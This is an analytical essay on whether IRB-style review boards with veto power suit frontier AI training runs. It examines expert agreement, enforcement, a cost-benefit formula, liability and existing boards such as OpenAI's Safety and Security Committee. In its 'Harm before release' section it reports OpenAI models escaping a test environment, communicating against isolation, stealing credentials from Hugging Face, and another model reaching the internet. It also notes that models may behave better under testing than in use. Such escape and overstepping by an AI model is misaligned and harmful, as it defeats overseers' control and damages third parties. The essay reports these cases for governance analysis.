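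## Whether the case for IRBs carries over to AI training runs

Carpenter and Ezell complain that people who compare AI regulation with the FDA have mostly relied on vague metaphors. The comparison with IRBs can be just as vague. Spelled out, the argument for giving a board a veto over training runs needs five premises:

1. The people who gain from the work should not be the only judges of its risk.
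2. Someone can judge the risk before the work starts.
3. A board can be both independent and competent.
4. Something compels the organisation to obey the board.
5. The harm the board prevents is greater than the cost of its delays and mistaken refusals.

A veto needs all five. If nothing compels the company to obey, for example, the board is only an adviser.

### Judging one's own work

James Shannon's worry about letting doctors be the only judges of their own experiments applies at least as well to AI companies. The doctors wanted knowledge, while an AI company also wants to make money and release its model before its competitors do. A patient can refuse to join a trial, but most of the people a frontier model might harm will never hear about the training run.

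AI companies have accepted a weak version of this premise. They have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The agreement is "nonbinding", according to a report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

But the premise supports outside review, not necessarily a veto. If an auditor publishes a critical report, the company is no longer the only judge of its own work, even though the auditor can't stop the run.

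### Forecasting what a model will do

An IRB usually judges a known procedure. Members can read how much of a drug each patient will get and how it affected animals, and patients can read the consent form and refuse. Before a training run, there is no model to examine, and nobody can ask the whole public for consent. A trial's risk is acceptable partly because the volunteers agree to it, so an AI review board would need some other authority for letting a company put the public at risk, perhaps a limit set by elected legislators.

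Carpenter and Ezell explain why the FDA has an easier job. Under what they call approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. This works for drugs because regulators mostly know where to look for harm. For instance, many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have spent decades learning to measure liver damage. Large trials then show how often it happens.

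Frontier AI has no such record. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the feared harms, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Red-teamers attack a model to find its flaws, but they tend to look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators' stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

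It is also harder to say what the regulator has approved. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can change a model's abilities by training it further or connecting it to other software. A board that approved a training run would therefore know little about some of the systems that people later built from it.

Companies can forecast some of a model's abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses one method in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from large amounts of text. Researchers use loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text, to forecast how strong it will be when pretraining ends. But loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to do things like write code and solve science problems. A board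 that relied on loss could miss many of the abilities it was most worried about.

Trends across models can also mislead. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* analyses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which jumped well above the company's earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above that trend on an index of ability. The trend rises by 13.6 points a year, so the model was less than a month ahead of it. A board using the trend would have predicted Opus 4.7's score closely but badly underestimated Mythos.

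IRBs also face uncertainty, especially when researchers first give a drug to people. Researchers deal with this by starting with a few volunteers and setting conditions for stopping. Checkpoint tests could do the same for a training run. The board should require them before it lets the company continue, because promises to test later are easy to break. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to do.

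Carpenter and Ezell also give a good reason to review AI before it is sold. A drug that fails in development usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. They therefore ask whether companies should need approval for a large training run as well as for deployment.

The main fears about AI concern what a model will do, or what people will do with it, after training. Decades of IRB decisions provide almost no evidence of how well a committee can judge such effects, because the Common Rule directs boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

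A board could more realistically judge a company's precautions, such as its security and its conditions for stopping a run, than predict what the model will do. This narrower job still matters, as the failure to pause the Penn gene therapy trial showed.

### Whether experts would agree

The best evidence on how consistently experts judge AI safety plans comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. To provide human judgements for comparison, ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

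Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53 percent of the time, about as often as they would by chance.

The discussions alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49 percent. But among the judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, which were less than a fifth of the comparisons, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, and capped how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experts agree 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

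The 77 percent figure is too high for a review board. People building a test can discard the cases that experts are unsure about, but a board has to decide on every run a company submits.

More time would resolve some of the disagreements. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But careful reading won't settle the 23 percent that came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21 percent that came from different views of what makes research valuable. The same problem would probably arise if board members had different expectations about how dangerous a model would be.

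This is still indirect evidence about a veto, because the researchers were choosing the better of two research ideas, not deciding whether a training run was too dangerous. They also had only about ten minutes per proposal (90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15), which a reader of the forum post on *TASTE* thought was too little for a considered opinion. A board could spend weeks on one run. The researchers agreed more when the gap in scores was larger, so experts might well agree that a plainly reckless run should not go ahead.

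IRBs have not solved this problem either. The board chairs surveyed by Shah and colleagues disagreed about an antibiotic even when they knew the exact chance that it would kill a child. Low agreement is therefore not an objection specific to AI review boards, but it makes the IRB record a less reassuring precedent.

A competent board also needs access to the company's evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR had a high level of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

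Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the supporting evidence. A board with a veto would have the same trouble explaining a refusal to the public. A law could require the company to show the board everything and let a court or a second panel read the secret parts.

Finding enough qualified reviewers might be easier for AI than for medical research, because very few companies train frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number at roughly five and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. A single well-staffed board could perhaps cover them all. But close supervision takes a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell note that in 2022 American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners.

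### Making a company obey

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and critic of IRBs, doubted that the IRB system could bind AI companies. Doctors go through IRBs because federal funders, medical journals, the FDA and hospitals all require it. A company such as OpenAI could do without federal grants, publish its findings online and ignore the FDA. He didn't know whether the government could require review regardless of funding.

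Alexander is right about the funding condition in the Common Rule, but the FDA already makes privately funded companies obey IRBs by controlling whether they can sell their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust, because their future profits depend on products it hasn't yet approved. An AI company that released a new model every few months would be in a similar position if it needed approval for each one.

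Congress would have to create that requirement. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models that gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Under such a law, a company would have to say what precautions it will take, but it wouldn't need permission to train.

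Some lawmakers want to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would combine a legal duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would also let the government block releases. The power to block releases would give companies a reason to cooperate earlier, since few would pay for a training run whose product they might not be allowed to sell. It would do less to restrain a company that mainly wanted the model for its own use, unless the law also covered internal deployment, as SAFE would.

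The government could also control access to computing power. Large training runs need so many chips that the companies supplying the computing power may notice a run that the developer hasn't reported. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests combining advance approval with reports on how data centres are used. Belfield would extend this abroad by barring countries from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

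Without something like this, a company could move its training to a country with weaker rules, though this isn't inevitable. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States and then moved towards the American standard.

A contract could partly bind a company to the board's decisions. For example, a company could promise its cloud provider not to start a large run without the board's approval, and the provider could shut off the computers if the company broke its promise. But the provider earns money from the run, and the two could agree to change the contract. This arrangement also wouldn't work for a company with its own data centres. A contract with the government would be closer to the funding condition that makes universities obey IRBs, but it would bind the company only while the company wanted the government's business.

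Dean Ball (2025) proposes a different bargain, in which private bodies overseen by the government would certify AI developers that chose to take part. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could attract companies that feared being sued, but a company that expected to be refused certification could stay out and accept the legal risk.

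### When a veto would be worth its cost

Even a competent board that companies had to obey could do more harm than good. On average, its veto is worth having if:

*p × q × H > c × d + f × B*

On the left, *p* is the chance that a training run would cause serious harm without the board, *q* is the share of such harm that the board would prevent, and *H* is the size of the harm. On the right, *c* is the cost of a month's delay, *d* is the number of months the review takes, *f* is the chance that the board wrongly blocks the run, and *B* is the value of the run.

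Suppose, using invented figures, that a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that the board would prevent 20 percent of such harm. The board then prevents $200 million of expected harm. If delay costs $100 million a month and the review takes half a month, the delay costs $50 million. A 1 percent chance of wrongly blocking a run worth $5 billion adds another $50 million in expected cost. The board is worth having in this example because the $200 million benefit exceeds the $100 million cost.

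The table changes one invented figure at a time. The last column gives the value of *q* at which the two sides are equal.

| Change to the example | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Share of harm the board must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | $100 million | 100% |
| Harm is $10 trillion | $2 billion | $100 million | 1% |
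| Review takes three months | $200 million | $350 million | 35% |
| Chance of wrongly blocking the run is 5% | $200 million | $300 million | 30% |

People who disagree about AI review boards may be putting different numbers into this formula. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can justify even a poor board, while someone who thinks it very unlikely would reject a nearly perfect one. If *H* includes human extinction, it can outweigh everything on the right side. But *B* can also be enormous if the model might cure major diseases, and there is no finished trial like ISIS-2 from which to estimate *B*.

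The value of *q* is unknown even for IRBs, after half a century of experience. Suppose the five unexpected deaths that Whitney found were the only ones the boards failed to prevent. If the boards prevented half of the deaths that would otherwise have happened, they saved five people. If they prevented 90 percent, they saved 45, and if they prevented 99 percent, they saved 495. The number saved is 5 × *q* / (1 − *q*), so the five deaths are consistent with the boards saving almost no one or hundreds of people.

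Two of three boards passed GAO's undercover test, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Even if GAO had picked the boards at random, the share of all boards that would pass could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent.

The formula also omits the testing that companies must do before seeking approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this testing, rather than the regulator's decision, is the main burden of approval regulation. The formula also leaves out how the prospect of review might change *q*. A company might plan a safer run, which would increase *q*, or become less careful because it expected the board to catch its mistakes, which would reduce *q*.

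### Crawford's ratchet

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, thinks reviewers are biased too. People blame them for approving something that kills, but rarely for the deaths of those who were waiting for approval. Reviewers therefore have good reason to add requirements and little reason to remove any, which Crawford calls a ratchet. In the formula, *d* and *f* would keep growing even if a board started out well.

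In one example, an FDA team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Another example is the environmental statements that federal agencies must write before major projects. The first ones were under ten pages, but those completed between 2013 and 2017 averaged 586 pages, partly because opponents kept suing agencies for leaving things out.

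Crawford's account of IRBs is less reliable. It repeats the mistaken claim that Ellen Roche's death set off the federal shutdowns, though the tightening that followed the shutdowns was real.

Some incentives also push reviewers toward leniency. Independent IRBs, for example, have a financial reason to please the companies whose studies they review. AI companies have far more money and influence than a patient waiting for a new drug, so they could press a board to be lenient.

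Carpenter and Ezell say that governments have deregulated in many fields and that there is no systematic evidence that regulation only ever moves in one direction. The revised Common Rule is an example, but it took decades of complaints, so a weaker version of Crawford's claim still holds, which is that rules usually loosen much more slowly than they tighten. A law creating an AI review board could allow for this by making its requirements expire unless Congress renewed them.

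Crawford would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause. In the early twentieth century, changes in the law made it easier for injured factory workers to get compensation. Employers then had a financial reason to prevent accidents, and injury rates eventually fell by around 90 percent. Better machinery may account for some of that fall, but the example shows an alternative to prior approval. For AI, the advantages of liability are that nobody has to forecast a model's abilities before training, companies don't have to wait for a committee, and they remain responsible for whatever the model does later. The SAFE AI Act would apply this idea by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

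Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion plans a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. If removing the danger would cost $2 billion, the company would expect to save money by leaving it in place. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay, and no payment would help people who had died.

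Factory owners could also learn from frequent small accidents, whereas the worst AI accident might come without many smaller ones before it. It might also be impossible to undo. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Crawford recounts that FDA agents tracked down about 95 percent of what the company had made, which may have saved thousands of lives. Agents could not round up a stolen AI model this way, because every thief could make more copies.

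Crawford doesn't claim liability solves everything, and a country can use both liability and vetoes. Liability works well for harms that are common enough to learn from and small enough to pay for. The case for a veto is stronger where the harm would be too large to compensate or impossible to reverse.

Finally, the formula treats delay as a loss, but some people want AI development to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination to slow frontier AI development. For someone who shares this view, *c* could be negative,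 and even a board that never caught a dangerous run might be worth having because it delayed training runs.

Slowing AI development is a poor reason to choose a review board. Slow paperwork would delay harmless runs along with dangerous ones, and the companies under review would fall behind any competitor the board didn't cover. If lawmakers want AI to advance more slowly, they could limit the pace directly, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, and judge the review board by how well it catches dangerous runs.

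## What review boards in AI organisations have done

No law yet gives an AI review board the veto that an IRB has, but companies and universities have set up their own boards. Some could only advise, while one at OpenAI can halt the release of a model.

Ordinary IRBs review little AI research. In *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to read the papers from two large AI conferences held between 2021 and 2023. About 9 percent of the papers involved collecting new data from people, and only 26 percent of those reported an independent ethics review. Some of the others may have had a review that they didn't report. Most of the remaining 91 percent probably had no human subjects for an IRB to protect.

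### Boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

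The board's vote didn't stop Axon, but public criticism, including from board members, may have. Outside members can resign publicly, which gives them some influence even without a veto. That influence depends on public attention, whereas an IRB can reject a study that nobody else has heard of.

In October 2014, after criticism of its newsfeed experiment, Facebook announced that an internal panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff would review sensitive studies, such as those about mental health. It did not say whether the panel could overrule a manager who wanted a study to go ahead, and did not promise to publish the panel's decisions.

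### Stanford's hold on grant money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review had more leverage because researchers could not receive their grants until they had completed it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, describe its first year in *ESR* (2021).

A Stanford institute that funds AI research first chose the proposals it wanted to support, then sent them to a faculty panel from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy. In a short statement with each proposal, the researchers described the risks to society and how their design would reduce them. Two panel members read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals and decided which researchers had to respond. It examined the research's long-range effects, which IRBs are not supposed to consider under the Common Rule.

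The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed-grant proposals, and in the end it supported all 41. The panel could have advised against a grant, but the institute kept the final decision.

The panelists' most common concern about the seed grant proposals was harm to particular groups of people, which they raised on 11 proposals. On eight, they asked whether the researchers had involved the people their system would affect. They also raised dual use, the danger that someone will use beneficial work for a harmful purpose, on eight. On 26 of the 35 proposals, they identified a risk that the researchers had left out.

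Some of the resulting promises were substantial. One team planned AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged. The panel worried that the software would focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the tutors with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity.

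Another team wanted to measure stress at work, which could help an employer spy on its staff. The panel asked for specific design features to prevent this. The researchers explained how they would protect their own data but not how they would prevent abuse once someone sold the technology. The panel then accepted their promise to explain the privacy features in all their papers, though such explanations seem unlikely to restrain an employer.

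Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, though 37 percent of those who had not had to respond to the panel would do so only if required. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One was reconsidering the whole project to put privacy first.

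These results are encouraging but weak. The respondents had won grants through the programme and might want another, so they had a reason to be polite about it. Some had applied partly because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues had not measured anyone's attitudes beforehand, had no comparison group, and could not tell whether any project went on to do less harm.

One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hardest question, whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. Lidz's team found the same weakness in IRB meetings. Another researcher had already collected the data that the panel asked about, so it was too late to change anything. This is slight evidence for reviewing work before it starts.

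### Boards in hospitals and banks

Some organisations let a board decide whether an algorithm goes into use. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) is based on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight described such a board at their organisation: four in health care, two in finance, one in government and one at a technology company.

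Five of the eight boards, all in health care or finance, could stop an algorithm's development or use. One decided by majority vote, one required unanimity, and another left the decision to its co-chairs. The government board, the technology board and the fourth health care board had no power to decide, and that health care board reviewed algorithms only when developers asked.

Hospitals and banks already answer to regulators and their staff are used to internal checks, which seems to have helped. Ten interviewees said that AI review works best when it is built into an organisation's existing bodies, such as a bank's risk management. Six mentioned support from senior leaders, which brought staff and funding.

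The most common obstacle was money. Thirteen interviewees said that responsible AI was in tension with profit, and seven said that people saw review as a cost because it slowed development. Three worried that companies would cut review staff in a downturn. One explained that these staff are often among the first to be cut because ordinary performance measures don't count the failures they prevent.

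Review times depended heavily on the setting. At one financial company, a low-risk model could get almost instant approval, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. At one health care organisation, the full process could take more than a year for a tool that would work with electronic patient records.

None of the boards had a good way to tell whether it was succeeding. Some counted reviews or approvals, and one bank used the absence of public failures. These measures can't distinguish a board that caught every dangerous model from one that never saw any.

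Hadley and colleagues consider these boards one of the more effective forms of internal control, but they base this on the opinions of people they chose for their involvement in responsible AI. The boards also seem to judge mostly tools built for a known purpose, whereas a reviewer of a frontier model can't list everything people will use it for.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks more like an IRB than any other body at a frontier developer, though it didn't start that way. In December 2023, OpenAI said its leaders would decide whether a model was safe to release and its board of directors could reverse their decision. The board formed the committee in May 2024. At first it only made recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024).

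In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee that no longer included Sam Altman, the chief executive. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee acquired some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter told the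 Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee was concerned with the whole range of safety and security issues, not only existential ones.

Review boards in AI organisations usually act after other people have decided. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

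Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and notes that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. It is impossible to tell whether two formal delays suggest a strict committee or a lenient one without knowing how many models it reviewed or what it asked OpenAI to fix.

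No committee at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is publicly known to have refused a training run or permanently blocked a release. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives had more of the final say, at least under the policies the companies published in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to deploy a model. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of Anthropic's directors, but did not need the trust's approval. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils.

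### Harm before release

The power to halt releases can't prevent harm that a model does during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Not For Private Gain traces the problem to May, when AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

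Researchers would have to report problems like these to an IRB, which could suspend the study. It is not publicly known whether anyone told OpenAI's committee about the warning signs in May and June. It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the tests. Delaware's conditions let the committee oversee development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure they include is halting a release. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's rights.

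OpenAI interrupted its training in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the interruption to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

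According to a Chinese news article, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The largest run had restarted by 28 August.

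This pause is the closest known case to a board stopping a training run, but it's unclear whether the committee ordered it, approved it or only heard about it. If the company's leaders made the decision, they could also reverse it. 刘 cites sceptics who wondered whether a "safety" pause might be a cover for a run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell, and a published decision from the committee would have helped.

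On 20 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after another model got out of its test environment and onto the internet. This comes from SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Verge report.

OpenAI released Astra in early September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably let this one through. In the framework, OpenAI had promised to specify the safeguards for a Critical model before any model reached that level. It had not done so when it labelled Astra Critical, according to Not For Private Gain, and in August it was still rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*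 (2026). The committee therefore had no published standard for deciding whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

### What the committee can find out

OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. By contrast, a large university such as Penn has an office to support its IRBs.

The committee gained expertise in September 2026, when it was joined by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a standard way of training models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A member who says this in public seems unlikely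 to approve everything, but his vote alone doesn't determine the committee's decisions.

Even an expert member depends on what the company's staff pass on. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. They denied being the source of a leak to the press and acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. Whoever is right about the firings, frightened staff would be a serious problem for the committee, because a board can't act on a danger it hasn't heard about. Unreported dangers were also part of the FDA's complaint in the Gelsinger case.

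Outside assessors could give the committee another source of information. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues found that AI companies hired outsiders to test particular models and safeguards, but found little evidence that anyone checked how the companies were governed or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. They suggested an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and could examine, for example, whether managers had overridden a safety control.

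In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement, which has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such assessors can report their findings to the committee and the public, but evaluating a model does not give them a veto over it.

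### Comparison with an IRB

The table sets these boards beside an IRB, starting with those that had the least power.

| Board | Legal duty | Outside members | Power to refuse | Power to stop | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Yes, where federal rules apply | At least one | Yes, and nobody inside can overrule it | Yes | No, but inspectors can read the minutes |
| Google's council | None | All | No | No | None |
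| Axon's board | None | Yes | No | No | Public reports |
| Facebook's panel | None | None | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Stanford's review | None, but a condition of the grant | None from outside the university | Could only advise it | Yearly check, with no stated power to stop | Combined results |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 policies | None to have a board | Executives decided | Executives only | Executives only | Policies but not decisions |
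| Eight algorithm review boards | Not reported | On at least one board | Five of eight | Five of eight | Mostly internal |
| OpenAI's committee | Conditions agreed with state officials | Directors who are not employees | Can halt a release | Not stated for training | None, though two delays came out in court |

IRBs are no better than most of these boards at publishing their decisions, but the law makes them harder to abolish. A university can't abolish its IRB and continue federally funded research on people, whereas Google could dissolve its council at will. OpenAI's committee would be harder to remove than Google's council because OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

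A study has to wait for its IRB's approval, but a release may not have to wait for approval from OpenAI's committee. Delaware's conditions let the committee halt a release but don't say that every release needs its approval. If a release can go ahead unless the committee objects, an overworked committee would let models through by falling behind.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet California law and the European Union's code of practice, and the company could face penalties in California if it breaks the framework. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and Not For Private Gain points out that it omits a promise in the older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. That promise is the commitment that most resembles an IRB's power to stop a study. OpenAI says the older framework still applies, but the promise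 is not in the document that California can enforce.
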